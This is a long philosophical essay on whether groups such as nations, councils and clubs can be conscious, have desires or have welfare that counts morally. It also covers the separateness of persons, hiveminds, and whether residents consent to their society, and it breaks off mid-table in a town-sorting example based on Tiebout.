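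1. Rabbits are conscious, since their brains and bodies are a lot like ours.
2. Intelligent aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies were very different.
3. Such aliens could be scattered in space, or composed of many smaller creatures, and still be conscious.
4. If rabbits are conscious, a scattered or composite being no cleverer than a rabbit could also be conscious.
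5. The United States has the features that materialists usually cite to explain why brains are conscious, and has them at least as much as a rabbit does.
6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, with experiences over and above those of its inhabitants.

Two invented species support the third step. The supersquids of Sirius are as clever and artistic as human beings, and their brains are spread across a thousand tentacles that communicate by light signals. They can detach the tentacles and send them off to hunt with almost no disruption to their thinking, because light travels so fast. One supersquid has learned English well enough to pass for a human in conversation. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be prejudice to call this creature unconscious just because water separates its parts.

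The antheads of Antares are imaginary beings that look like woolly mammoths. They make friends, hold political office and enjoy Shakespeare, though they think about ten times more slowly than we do. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and none of the insects knows anything about Shakespeare. If we met antheads and got to know them, we would presumably think they were conscious, and learning about the insects might not change our minds.

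Schwitzgebel connects these creatures with rabbits by imagining the squidbit, an animal with detachable limbs and about a rabbit's intelligence. Over many generations its limbs become more independent, until its central body does little except reproduce and the limbs live together inside a mobile hive. He asks where in this history a sharp line divides an individual from a group.

Schwitzgebel then describes how the United States might look to a planet-sized alien, as one large thing with people among its parts. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The country has about 300 million people, and a human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. People spend most of their time looking at surroundings that other people have shaped, so he counts 1/300 of this visual stimulation as information passing between people, which also gives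 10¹⁴ connections.

This way of counting is generous, since a glance at a wall that somebody once painted could qualify as a message. Schwitzgebel agrees that the quantity of information isn't enough for consciousness, because a huge computer download would not be conscious. The information also has to guide behaviour. The United States seems to meet this condition, and he doubts that a hamster uses information any better. The American army marches round mountains, government agencies watch for dangerous asteroids, and the Census Bureau counts the population, which looks like a form of self-monitoring.

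The fourth step seems to be the weakest. We think rabbits have experiences largely because their nervous systems resemble ours, and we would think the same of antheads because they talk about their feelings and write about consciousness. We have neither kind of evidence for squidbits or the United States. Spokespeople for the United States announce what it will do about Iran, but they don't report what it is like to be the United States. A materialist could therefore accept that rabbits and antheads are conscious while withholding judgement on anything for which we have neither kind of evidence. Schwitzgebel would probably answer that this makes likeness to human beings the measure of consciousness, and that a materialist who does this needs to explain why that likeness matters.

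### What Schwitzgebel leaves open

Schwitzgebel concludes only that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true, and he thinks nobody should be very confident of materialism. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can take the argument as a reason to reject materialism, or look for a principled criterion that excludes countries without also excluding rabbits and aliens. He also suggests that the argument may only show that philosophers should not hope for a theory of mind that covers every possible being.

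The philosopher Ned Block had used a similar case in 1978 to argue for the opposite conclusion. He imagined the people of China forming a communication network that copied the functional organisation of a human brain. Block thought it absurd to regard this nation as conscious. If he is right, functionalists who say that a brain's organisation is enough for consciousness are mistaken.

One natural explanation is that consciousness requires something biological. John Searle, who denied that machines built of beer cans and windmills could be conscious, allowed that physical mechanisms other than brains might produce consciousness, but did not say which. Schwitzgebel objects that anyone who relies on common sense to deny that the beer cans are conscious should also rely on it to accept that a Martian who talks and acts intelligently is conscious. Defenders of Block's intuition then have to explain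 what neurons and Martian biology have in common, and the obvious candidates, such as complex information processing and self-monitoring, are also found in the United States. Bryce Huebner adds that it is just as hard to imagine how a mass of neurons, blood and bones could be conscious, although we know that some are.

Materialists could also require signals to be fast and closely synchronised, as the philosopher Andy Clark has suggested for human brains. This would exclude the United States, but no matter how well a planet-sized alien could talk, it would also be excluded if signals took hours to cross its brain.

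### An exception for groups whose members think about them

Another way to block the conclusion is to deny that one conscious being can be part of another. Schwitzgebel calls this an anti-nesting principle. Hilary Putnam adopted one in the 1960s for pain, mainly to avoid saying that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single creature. Block replied with a story in which tiny conscious organisms enter a woman's brain and take over the work of some neurons. She talks and behaves exactly as before, yet Putnam's principle implies that she has stopped feeling anything.

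In *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, François Kammerer (2015) proposes a narrower principle that avoids this result. Suppose a whole is organised in a way that would normally give it some conscious state. Kammerer holds that it nevertheless lacks that state if two conditions are met:

- Some part of the whole has a job that requires it to have conscious thoughts, wishes or other mental states about the whole.
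- Without any part doing a job of that kind, the whole would no longer have the organisation that normally produces the conscious state.

The insects in an anthead have no thoughts about the anthead, so it can be conscious. Block's organisms may know which woman's brain they are in, but ordinary neurons could do their work, so she can be conscious too. The United States is different, because it could not behave in the complex ways Schwitzgebel describes if no Americans knew it existed. They vote, enlist and pay taxes partly because of what they think about their country.

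The principle applies to particular conscious states, so a being can have some and lack others. If the tiny organisms decided to make the woman talk about a theorem far beyond human understanding, she would still hear herself speak, but she would have no conscious thoughts about the theorem.

Kammerer's principle also rules out consciousness more readily in organised groups than in loose ones. A council depends on officers who think about the council and what it has resolved. The pensioner and the mask seller, who helped to slow infections for reasons of their own, need not have thought about their society. If their behaviour ever formed part of something complex enough to be conscious, the principle would not rule out its consciousness. Kammerer accepts this, and says that people could already belong to a conscious group without knowing it.

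Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that this concedes most of what he wanted, since he chose the United States only as the most plausible example. He also isn't sure that the principle excludes the United States, by which he means something like the residents together with their computers and other belongings. People may instead think of the government, the nation or the land, none of which is the thing whose consciousness is in question.

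He also objects that the principle makes a group's experience depend on its members' private motives. In his example, Leo belongs to a conscious group and manages the video feeds that let the group see one sector of an ocean trench. On Monday he knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns of it and carries on. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he thinks the group would otherwise lose sight of the trench. By Thursday he feels better and no longer needs this reason. On one reading of "requires", the group stops seeing the trench on Wednesday and sees it again on Thursday, although the feeds and everything the group does stay the same.

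Kammerer could answer that Leo's job doesn't require thoughts about the group, since he did it without them on Monday. But the principle allows for beings that behave exactly like people and have no experiences. If such beings could take over any job in a country, no job would require conscious thoughts, and the principle would never exclude anything. Perhaps some reading in between would work, but Kammerer would have to say what it is.

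Schwitzgebel's remaining objection is to Kammerer's reason for the principle. Kammerer says that we should not ascribe consciousness to something if the mental states of other subjects already explain its behaviour, because simpler explanations are better. But this reasoning could also rule out human consciousness, since cells might explain everything a person does, and limiting it to groups looks designed to produce the desired answer. Group explanations are also sometimes the simpler ones. "The army landed there because it was the clearest route to the capital" is much shorter than an account of what every general and private wanted.

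### How integrated a society is

List agrees with Schwitzgebel that a state can have beliefs and goals of its own, but argues that it has little or no conscious experience. He relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, according to which a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another. A number called Φ (phi) measures this dependence.

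List uses a simplified definition of Φ by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Divide the system into two parts, A and B. Fix the present state of A, set B at random, and work out how uncertain the next state of A becomes:

$$EI(B \to A) = H(Y_A \mid X_A)$$

Here X_A is the present state of A, Y_A is its next state, and H is uncertainty measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If A hardly depends on B, setting B at random makes little difference and the result is close to zero. Repeating the calculation with A and B swapped and adding the two results gives the total for this division of the system. Of all possible divisions, the one that defines Φ has the lowest total relative to the number of components in its smaller part, and Φ is that division's total.

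An invented example shows how a pair of people can be less integrated than either of them. Suppose Ruth and Colin each have a brain made of two switches, and at every step each switch copies the previous setting of the other switch in the same brain. One link joins the brains. When Colin's first switch is on, Ruth's second switch takes the opposite of her first switch's previous setting.

| System | Where it divides most easily | Φ |
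|---|---|---|
| Ruth | between her two switches | 2 bits |
| Colin | between his two switches | 2 bits |
| Ruth and Colin together | between the two people | 1 bit |

Within each brain, setting one switch at random makes the other completely unpredictable, which gives one bit in each direction. Between the brains, setting Colin's switches at random makes one of Ruth's unpredictable, but setting hers at random has no effect on his, so the total is one bit. Every other way of dividing the pair splits at least one brain and has a higher total for its size.

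Tononi adds an exclusion postulate, which says that when systems overlap or contain one another, only the most integrated of them is conscious. Ruth and Colin would therefore each be conscious, but the pair would not. Tononi defends the postulate partly by Occam's razor, the principle that one should not suppose more things exist than necessary. He and the neuroscientist Christof Koch also argue that each experience has exactly the content it has, no more and no less, and infer that only one level of a system can produce it.

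Real groups are too complicated for anyone to calculate Φ, but List gives three reasons to expect a low value, far below that of a mouse's brain:

- Large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units, whose members depend on each other more than on other units.
- Even a central body such as a board of directors would keep working in a fairly orderly way if a random process replaced some of its members, because the rest would adapt and the procedures would hold.
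- Most of the information processing happens inside people's heads, and the links between them contribute less.

The last reason resembles a suggestion that the philosopher David Chalmers made to Schwitzgebel without endorsing it. If two intelligent people ran an anthead from inside its hump, talking to each other, almost all of the thinking would happen inside the two people, so it would be easy to doubt that the anthead had experiences of its own. Schwitzgebel replies that 300 million people exchange vastly more information than two, and that much of our own thinking may happen in specialised parts of the brain that then share their results. This is a reasonable reply to Chalmers, but it gives no reason to think that Φ is high for the United States, because a system can exchange a lot of information and still be easy to divide into parts that depend little on each other.

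Under the exclusion postulate, a group would lack consciousness if each member had a higher Φ than the group, even if the group's Φ were substantial. But the postulate has strange consequences. Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many ballot questions that the electorate becomes more integrated than any voter's brain. All the voters would lose consciousness, and one extra ballot could cause this without changing anything they said or did. List's argument still works without the postulate if he is right that groups have low Φ.

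### The reply from tennis partners and platoons

In *What it might be like to be a group agent* (2021), Max Kramer argues that List's reasons apply to some groups but not others. People in a company's human resources department may hardly care what its publicists are doing, but tennis doubles partners must each watch the ball and know that the other is watching it. If a random process replaced one of them, the other would have to cover the whole court. Long-term couples rely on each other to remember things, and people in a brainstorming session connect ideas that no single person brought to it.

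Kramer also rejects the exclusion postulate. Several people can each have a definite experience of the same scene, so a group's experience could also be definite without replacing its members' experiences. A group may also have information that no member has. If each person in a club knows only their own age, a suitably organised club could still register which age is most common.

Kramer expects that if groups had experiences, they would be occasional and limited to what the group was doing. A platoon might see and hear through its soldiers while it was in action, but it probably wouldn't feel their boots. A company would be unconscious outside working hours. It remains unclear how several people's points of view could combine into a new one. Sam Coleman argues that they can't, because if one person sees only red and another sees only blue, no single subject could have both experiences.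 Kramer follows Roelofs in answering that the experiences could change as they enter the group's point of view, so that the group sees red alongside blue.

Kramer's examples show that groups differ, but they don't establish that any group has a high Φ. He mainly counts information relevant to the group's task, whereas List's measure covers everything that happens in the physical system. Two tennis players depend on each other for the next shot, but far more goes on inside each player's brain than passes between them. The examples also support a high Φ for small teams more than for societies. A country contains many households, firms and towns that affect one another only slightly from day to day, as List's first reason would suggest.

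The weight of List's argument depends on the theory, which remains disputed. List supports it with evidence that a magnetic pulse to the brain sets off a complex, widespread response in a conscious person but a local or uniform one in an unconscious person. The theory may also explain why the cerebellum seems to produce no experience although it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex. Aaronson has objected that a system could do nothing but mechanical arithmetic and still have a very high Φ. Tononi accepts that even a single light sensor has a minimal amount of consciousness. In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, a label that other researchers rejected.

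List needs only the claim that a conscious system must have a high Φ, so Aaronson's example doesn't refute him. But a different theory may lead to a different answer. Global workspace theory links consciousness to a central exchange that collects information from specialised processes and makes it available to all of them. List grants that an organised group could have such an exchange, and a national news service or a cabinet office might seem to qualify. However, he questions whether the theory explains experience or only awareness.

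### A mild kind of consciousness

Pettit accepts group consciousness of some kind in "Consciousness Incorporated" (2018). According to Schwitzgebel's *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Pettit hopes for a mild version that is interesting to philosophers without being too "challenging and mysterious". Schwitzgebel finds it hard to tell how far this commits Pettit to group experience, partly because the two use different vocabularies.

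If the mild version is awareness in List's sense, it fits Pettit's view that groups speak for themselves and keep track of their commitments. A council can then be conscious of a haulier's application, in the sense that the application is on its agenda and affects what it does, without feeling anything. If Pettit means something that is felt, he needs to argue that speaking and keeping track of commitments involve feeling. His earlier remark that group persons are robotic suggests that he means only awareness.

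### Whether a mind needs experience

Most of the philosophers discussed so far treat group goals and group feelings as separate questions. Matthew Baddorf connects them in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility* (2016). He argues that groups have no minds because having a mind requires the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, which groups lack. On this view, if desires are states of minds, a council can't have desires.

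Baddorf's first premise comes from a theory of how thoughts can be about things. A written sentence is about lorries only because people use it that way. On this theory, some experiences are about things without anyone using them that way, and other states count as mental only if they are suitably connected to experiences. A sleeping woman's memory of her wedding belongs to her mind because it is connected to experiences she has had and can have again. A virus has no mind, however cleverly it seems to behave, because it has no experiences for its states to be connected to.

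The council's policy is also connected to the experiences of councillors and officers. Baddorf considers this using the example of Otto, who has a poor memory and writes everything down in a notebook. Some philosophers think the notebook is literally part of Otto's memory. Baddorf argues that even if it is, it belongs to Otto's mind, and there is no second mind consisting of Otto and his notebook. Similarly, an office calendar might be part of several workers' memories without giving the office a mind.

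Baddorf grants that groups have states that guide what they do, that these states can be about things in a derived way, and that they may play exactly the same roles as mental states. A functionalist will reply that a group needs nothing more to have a desire, and that the council's refusal of the bypass explains just as much even if it is called an imitation.

The disagreement is partly about what the word "desire" should cover, but each side also faces a difficult case. Functionalists have difficulty with Galen Strawson's imagined creatures that feel pleased and displeased but can't act, which Baddorf thinks plainly have minds. Baddorf's view implies, and he accepts, that a being with no experiences would want nothing, even if it behaved exactly like a human, talked about its plans and pursued them for decades. Someone who rejects that conclusion can say that groups have functional desires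 and only their members have felt ones.

His second premise has less support. Baddorf says that hardly anyone believes groups have experiences, and that if they did, people would have a reason to avoid hurting groups, which conflicts with ordinary moral views. Kramer answers that an appeal to intuition assumes what it is meant to prove, and that an inconvenient moral consequence doesn't show that groups can't be conscious.

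### What people find natural to say

These arguments rely heavily on intuitions, so experimenters have asked what people who aren't philosophers think. List reports that participants in a study Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published in 2008 were much less willing to ascribe conscious feelings to groups than to ascribe intentions that involve no feeling. On this pattern, people would accept that a company intends to open a factory but would be reluctant to say that it is enjoying the opening. The finding fits the distinction between functional and felt desires well.

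In 2010, Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian qualified this picture, concluding from a study that the intuition that there is nothing it is like to be a group is partly specific to certain cultures. In 2013, Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols questioned whether people ascribe mental states to groups at all. Their experiments suggested that when people accept a sentence about what a company thinks, they usually have its members in mind, much as Quinton's translation predicts.

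Such studies can show how people understand sentences about groups, and they can refute a philosopher's claim that everyone shares his reaction. They can't show whether a group has experiences, since nobody can independently check the answers. Even if everyone agreed that countries feel nothing, that might only be because people recognise feelings by faces, voices and bodies, which countries lack. This limit affects Block's case against the conscious nation, Baddorf's claim that groups feel nothing, and Schwitzgebel's argument, which depends on readers agreeing that a talking mammoth full of insects would be conscious.

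## Whether a society's desires would count morally

Even if the council in the invented town really wants to stop the bypass, it doesn't follow that stopping it would be good for the council, or that anyone should weigh the council's good against the wishes of the 60 residents who want the road. Philosophers use "welfare" or "well-being" for how well things go for someone, and they have mostly asked about the welfare of people and animals. If groups such as states also have welfare of their own, citizens may have a reason to make sacrifices for their state even when none of them gains.

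### From satisfied desires to a group's welfare

On the simplest desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, a person is better off to the extent that her desires are fulfilled and worse off to the extent that they aren't, whether or not she feels satisfied. A woman who wants her novel to find readers benefits when it does, even if she never hears about it.

In *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 2026), Rei Takahashi applies this theory to groups. A charity has goals and plans, and functionalists can count these as desires. If the same theory of welfare holds for everything that has welfare, the charity is better off when it gets what it wants. Other theories also suggest that groups can have welfare. Some philosophers think that achievement and knowledge are good for whoever has them, and a charity can achieve things. Hedonists think that only pleasure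 matters, but some of them define pleasure as being pleased about something, an attitude that need not involve any feeling. Of the main theories, only those that require felt experience seem to exclude groups.

Something could also be good for a group's members but bad for the group. Takahashi imagines a company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. All its employees and shareholders are better off, but we might still say that the increases were bad for the company because it is losing assets. An individualist could answer that they were bad for the company only in the sense that rust is bad for a car, which has no welfare of its own.

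Takahashi makes these claims only about organised groups that have some way of making decisions. They could apply to the Norwegian state, but not to a loosely structured population, even one that manages to flatten an infection curve.

### Whether welfare requires consciousness

Most philosophers who write about welfare think that only things with the capacity for phenomenal consciousness have welfare. Takahashi grants for the sake of argument that groups lack this capacity, but argues that this consciousness requirement has too little support.

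Hedonism about felt pleasure would support this requirement, but most theorists deny that only experiences affect welfare. Takahashi argues that even a hedonist could reject it. In his example, Daisy loses all capacity for pleasure, pain and desire in a car accident, but she is awake and can still hold a conversation. A hedonist should say that she still has a level of welfare, which is now zero, because she is worse off than before. So something can have a level of welfare even if it cannot do well or badly, and perhaps groups are always at zero.

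The trouble with this example is that Daisy is conscious. The philosopher Andrew Lee (2025) uses a very similar case in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* to argue for the opposite view. He imagines a being called Zero that can experience nothing but grey and has no desires. A photon has an electric charge of zero, while the number three has no charge at all. Lee thinks Zero likewise has a welfare level of zero, rather than no welfare level, because Zero is conscious. An unconscious club could still have no welfare level at all.

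The requirement also explains why apples and chairs have no welfare. Takahashi replies that a weaker requirement explains this equally well: a thing has welfare only if it has the capacity for consciousness or has a part that has welfare. A chair fails this test, but a club passes it because its members have welfare.

Takahashi's counterexample to the original requirement is Ian, who loses the capacity for consciousness at five because of brain damage. He recovers after 30 years, has another accident five years later, spends 30 more years in a vegetative state, recovers again, and dies at 75. We can say that Ian's life was unfortunate for him, so his life as a whole has a level of welfare. But he lacked the capacity for consciousness for 60 of his 75 years, and Takahashi doubts that Ian, taken over his whole life, satisfies the requirement. If a whole life can satisfy it because some stages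 of that life are conscious, a group might satisfy it because its members are conscious.

The natural reply is that Ian satisfies the requirement because he was capable of consciousness at some time. Takahashi answers that anyone who says this must explain why that is enough for Ian when conscious members aren't enough for a group. A fairly good explanation is that the experiences of the four-year-old and of the man of 37 both belong to Ian, while the experiences of a club's members belong to ten different people. If the club isn't conscious, none of those experiences belongs to it. The comparison between stages of a life and members of a group works only if this difference doesn't matter.

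The weaker requirement is only a necessary condition for welfare, as Takahashi acknowledges, so it wouldn't show that any group has welfare. The positive case still depends on the step from satisfied desires to welfare, which Lee offers a way to block. He distinguishes what makes something better off from what makes it the kind of thing that can have a level of welfare at all. An object's weight depends on its mass, but only objects in a gravitational field have weight. Likewise, someone could hold that welfare consists in satisfied desires and that even thermostats have desires, but that only conscious beings benefit when their desires are satisfied. Lee doesn't favour this combination, but it is consistent, and anyone who accepts it can agree that the council has desires but deny that it has welfare.

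Lee himself thinks consciousness is what makes something a subject of welfare. He points out that it is odd to ask whether you are doing better or worse than McDonald's. We say that a company's interests have suffered, but we also say that a beehive is flourishing and that alcohol is bad for the liver. Few people think a liver has welfare in the sense that its owner does.

He also objects to theories that offer two ways of qualifying for welfare without saying what they have in common. Takahashi suggests that a conscious being and a group of conscious beings both contain the capacity for consciousness, and that a whole can have a property because its parts do, as an apple is red because its skin is. But many properties don't work this way, since a train full of sleeping passengers isn't asleep. Takahashi would have to show that welfare works like redness in this respect.

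Lee largely assumes the link between consciousness and welfare, so he won't persuade someone who finds the comparison with McDonald's sensible. But his view excludes chairs, livers and companies for the same reason, and neither Daisy nor Ian requires anyone to reject it.

List reaches a similar conclusion about rights. In *Group Agency*, he and Pettit argued that we should hold group agents responsible for what they do but give them fewer rights than people. Critics, including Briggs (2012) in *The normative standing of group agents*, questioned this difference, which is hard to justify if groups and people are agents in the same functional sense. List now suggests that only something with the capacity for consciousness can matter morally in its own right, and he thinks groups have almost none. On this view, any right we give a company must serve individuals. The right to make contracts usually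 does. He is more doubtful about companies' right to spend freely on political campaigns, which the US Supreme Court recognised in *Citizens United*. List calls his argument that groups lack consciousness tentative, so his conclusion about rights is at least as tentative.

### Ten claims or eleven

Suppose all ten members of a music club want a summer festival. The club has voted to hold one, and its secretary is looking for a field. Say each member would gain one unit of welfare from the festival, while the neighbours, who would prefer a quiet weekend, would lose 10.5 units in total. If only people count, the festival does more harm than good, since the members gain only 10 units. But if satisfying the club's own desire is worth another unit, the total gain is 11 and the festival does more good than harm.

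The neighbours will complain that counting the club's desire as well as its members' desires counts the same wish twice. They are right if "the club wants a festival" is a summary of what the members want, but they may be wrong if the club has a corporate desire that guides the secretary whatever the members feel. Takahashi holds that a group's welfare is distinct from its members' even when the two coincide, which would make eleven agreeing claims, ten from the members and one from the club. But Takahashi is inclined to give groups only partial moral status, and the club would have to count for more than half a person to change the result. Lee and List would count only the members' ten claims. They can allow that the club has a desire of its own and still deny that the festival benefits anyone besides people.

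The one unit I gave the club was arbitrary, and it is hard to see how anyone could do better. If a group's desires are all-or-nothing, as Pettit once allowed, the club's wish has no strength to measure. Extra claims would also be easy to produce. The same ten people could found a second club with the same rules, pass the same resolution and add a twelfth claim, which would give the neighbours a reason to start clubs too.

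An eleventh claim might also count something twice even if the club's desire is distinct. A member may want to hear the music and also want the club to succeed because she has put many evenings into it. Her own claim already includes both wishes. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, think that such interests explain why we seem to owe things to organisations. In their view, people have an interest in taking part in groups that succeed, and we respect that interest by treating the groups as if they had claims on us.

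Lovett and Riedener developed this view because a promise made to a club isn't simply owed to the members who agreed to it. Suppose a farmer promised the club the use of his field, and everyone who was a member at the time has since left. The farmer still seems to owe the field to the club, and he can't make up for breaking his promise by taking the former members out to dinner. Lovett and Riedener nevertheless conclude that the club only appears to have a claim of its own, and that the farmer must keep his promise out of respect for its members.

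Now suppose that twenty years have passed and none of the members wants a festival any more. The club's rules still require one, so the secretary books the field every spring and finds another if it floods. The club still desires a festival, and counting that desire would no longer mean counting any member's desire twice.

If group welfare counts, cancelling the festival harms the club, so its ten members have some reason to give up a weekend for something none of them wants. If only individual welfare counts, they have no such reason, though they may have others. For example, someone may have left the club money for the festival, or a café may depend on the crowds. Without reasons like these, it is surely sensible to change the rules. The members also seem to wrong no one by telling the farmer that they no longer need his field. The eleventh claim looked most plausible when ten people supported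 it, which suggests that most of its force came from them.

### The separateness of persons

Someone who denies that a society has welfare of its own can still aim for the largest total of its members' welfare. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this treats a society like one person. A man who has a tooth out accepts pain now to avoid more pain later, and he is the one who benefits. Rawls thought utilitarians reason the same way about whole societies. If 60 residents each gain two units of welfare from the bypass and 40 each lose two, the total rises by 40 units. But the time other people save on their way to work doesn't compensate a woman who loses her garden.

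Rawls traced the mistake to an imagined impartial spectator, who takes on everybody's desires as if they were his own and then satisfies them as fully as possible. In his words, utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Utilitarians can reply that they add up welfare because each person's welfare matters equally, not because they think society is a very large person. Harsanyi's theorem, for instance, yields a weighted sum without assuming any such being. This reply answers Rawls's account of where utilitarians went wrong, but it doesn't help the woman with the garden.

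Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own good. He thought there are only different people with their own lives, and that whoever uses one of them to benefit others simply uses him. He drew the more radical conclusion that individuals have rights that nobody may override to increase the total good, and that taxing people to redistribute wealth violates those rights. Rawls agreed that persons are separate but thought that justice requires a fair division of the benefits of cooperation.

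Pettit (2005), in *Rawls's political ontology*, explains the disagreement between Rawls and Nozick by their different views of what a people is. Nozick imagined several Robinson Crusoes who live on separate islands and eventually learn of one another. He held that, apart from any contracts they make, they have the same basic claims on each other as members of a society do. This makes sense if a people is merely a collection of individuals. Rawls thought that cooperation creates claims of justice that the islanders lack, although a rich islander might still have a duty of benevolence to help a poor one. Nozick found it mysterious that cooperation would make this difference.

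Pettit argues that Rawls saw a people as a civicity, Pettit's term for something between a collection and an agent. Its members seldom agree about what their government should do, but by arguing about it they come to accept some considerations as relevant. You may oppose a public health service that I support, yet agree that protecting the poor from severe deprivation is important. Citizens can then expect the government to justify its actions by such considerations. They can make claims on one another as fellow citizens, much as friends can, without signing a contract or forming a larger being with desires of its own.

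Pettit also thinks Rawls was too quick to dismiss as incoherent the idea that a people could be a single agent. A people could in principle organise itself as one, although modern peoples haven't. Even if one did, the complaint about separateness would remain. The council is plausibly a group agent already, but a councillor who loses her garden to one of its schemes gets nothing back just because the council achieves its goal. The complaint would be answered only if those who lost also shared in the gain, as the man with the bad tooth does.

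### If people merged

John Danaher and Steve Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, argue that people might one day be joined closely enough to form a hivemind, and that this might be desirable. They describe two kinds of unity. People are rationally unified to the extent that they share beliefs, desires and plans and deliberate as one, and phenomenally unified to the extent that they share experiences. In a loose hivemind, individuals together form a further agent that matters morally. In a complete one, they have dissolved into that agent and no longer matter separately.

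Danaher and Petersen think couples and companies already have some rational unity, but people usually exaggerate when they call a state a single agent. Sharing experiences would take new technology, such as an implant that works as part of several brains at once. A grandmother could then watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. If each new device were only slightly more intimate than the last, people might approach a complete merger without any step seeming outrageous.

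Part of their case is a plea for open minds. Moral views have changed enormously, as they have on slavery, and the Western emphasis on the individual is fairly recent. We should therefore be willing to consider that it is mistaken. This is reasonable, but it applies to almost any moral view, including the view that people should merge. Danaher and Petersen accept that we need some standards to judge the alternatives, so they also argue that a hivemind could provide four things that people already value:

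- Intimacy: merging would remove the mental barriers that remain even between lovers.
- Achievement: problems in science and industry increasingly need large teams, and closer unity could help to solve them.
- Impartiality: people who no longer saw themselves as separate would have less reason to favour themselves.
- Meaning: members would belong to something larger, which might also outlive their bodies.

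The case for achievement seems the strongest, since a cure for cancer is valuable whoever finds it. The case for impartiality is weaker. If I care about your pain because it has become mine, I am looking after myself, and nobody is left for me to be generous to. Intimacy raises a similar problem, because it seems to need two people. Danaher and Petersen answer that partial mergers would preserve some separateness, and that the ideal of intimacy doesn't require us to stop at partial mergers.

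In the festival example, merging the ten members into one mind with one stream of experience would also leave one claim instead of ten. Unless that mind enjoyed the festival ten times as much as a single member would have, the festival would produce less total welfare. A partial merger might leave no definite number of claims.

Christine Korsgaard and Tim Christie give reasons to think that people can't simply stop being individuals. Korsgaard points out that each of us has one body and must settle on one plan for it, even when our motives conflict. Christie adds that human beings are physically separate organisms, unlike the members of an ant colony. Danaher and Petersen reply that both arguments depend on present technology. They also cite Galen Strawson, who reports that he experiences himself as a succession of short-lived selves. But his report is about how one person's life is connected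 over time, and someone who feels little connection with himself ten years ago can still be sure that the toothache he has now is his own.

Regimes that put the collective first have sacrificed millions of people, which is another reason for caution. Danaher and Petersen respond that communists wanted equality and an end to capitalism, not a group mind, and that much of the suffering came from coercion. They therefore insist that joining a hivemind should require consent.

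This raises the question of whether anyone could validly consent to give up being an individual. We don't think people can consent to slavery. Danaher and Petersen reply that a slave remains a person who has lost her freedom, whereas someone who merges completely is no longer there to be unfree. They compare complete merger to voluntary euthanasia, and recommend trying a partial merger first, while leaving is still possible. On their view, the woman with the garden would have no complaint against the town after a complete merger, but only because she would no longer exist as a separate person.

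## The view that people choose their society by leaving or staying

Danaher and Petersen think nobody should join a hivemind without first agreeing to it. But people are born into ordinary societies, so a child of Norwegian parents is Norwegian long before she can agree to anything. Some philosophers and economists still think that adults choose their society, because an adult who could leave and doesn't has in effect chosen to live there. Their case combines an old argument about promises with a modern one about how people choose which town to live in.

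### Staying as a way of agreeing

In 399 BC a jury in Athens sentenced Socrates to death, and his friend Crito offered to get him out of prison. In *The Speech of the Laws*, part of Plato's dialogue *Crito*, Socrates refuses after imagining what the city's laws would say to him. They would say that any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city works may move to another city with his property. If he stays, he enters "an implied contract" to obey the laws. He may try to persuade the city that a command is wrong, but if he fails he must obey, even when a court has judged him unjustly.

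Plato also has the laws compare themselves to Socrates' parents and teachers, whom he would have to obey even if he had never been free to leave. Only the contract supports the idea that he chose Athens, and Plato makes the evidence for it as strong as he can. Socrates gave clearer signs of liking his city than most people do. He had left it only for military service and one festival, had raised children there, and could have proposed banishment as his punishment at his trial.

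John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), required less of the person who stays. He held that no father can bind his son, so a child is born a subject of no government and chooses one as an adult. He thought people overlook this choice because each person makes it separately on coming of age. Most never state their consent, but anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to its laws and must obey them while the stay or ownership lasts. An owner who sells the land is free to join another society or found one on empty land.

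According to Locke, living quietly under a country's laws does not make anyone a member of it, since foreigners may do so all their lives. Membership requires an express promise, and someone who has made that promise can never leave for another society unless the government collapses or expels him. The view that people choose their society by staying therefore needs both Plato's claim that a resident becomes a full party to the arrangement and Locke's claim that someone who has consented only tacitly can end the arrangement by leaving.

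David Hume replied that a poor man who speaks no foreign language is not really free to leave. Even when someone can afford to leave, their staying is hard to interpret without knowing how much they would have given up by going.

### Six households and two towns

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout worked out what would happen if people could move freely between towns. He was responding to Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave, who thought that no market could reveal how much people want public goods such as street lighting. If a town taxes each household by how much it says it values the lights, every household has a reason to understate that value and let the others pay. A vote avoids this problem, but it records only a yes or a no. A household that moves to a town with better services and higher taxes has to pay those taxes, so it has no reason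 to move unless it thinks the services are worth the extra tax.

Tiebout's model is deliberately extreme. It assumes that:

- Households can move freely, and go wherever the taxes and services suit them best.
- They know what every town offers, and there are many towns.
- Nobody has to live near a job. (Tiebout supposed that everyone lived on dividends.)
- One town's services neither help nor harm its neighbours.
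- Each set of services has a number of residents at which it costs least per head. Towns below that size try to attract people, and towns above it try to discourage them.

To see how the sorting works in a much smaller example, suppose six households live in two towns, Upton and Netherby. Each town votes on whether to run a library and evening buses, which together cost each household in the town $1,000 a year in tax, no matter how many households live there.

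| Household | Starts in | Yearly value of the service to them | Gain or loss if the town runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adlers | Upton | $1,900 | +$900 |
| Bakers | Upton | $1,600 | +$600 |
| Costas | Upton | $300 | −$700 |
| Dunns | Netherby | $1,400 | +$400 |
| Evanses | Netherby | $500 | −$500 |
| Foxes | Netherby | $200 | −$800 |

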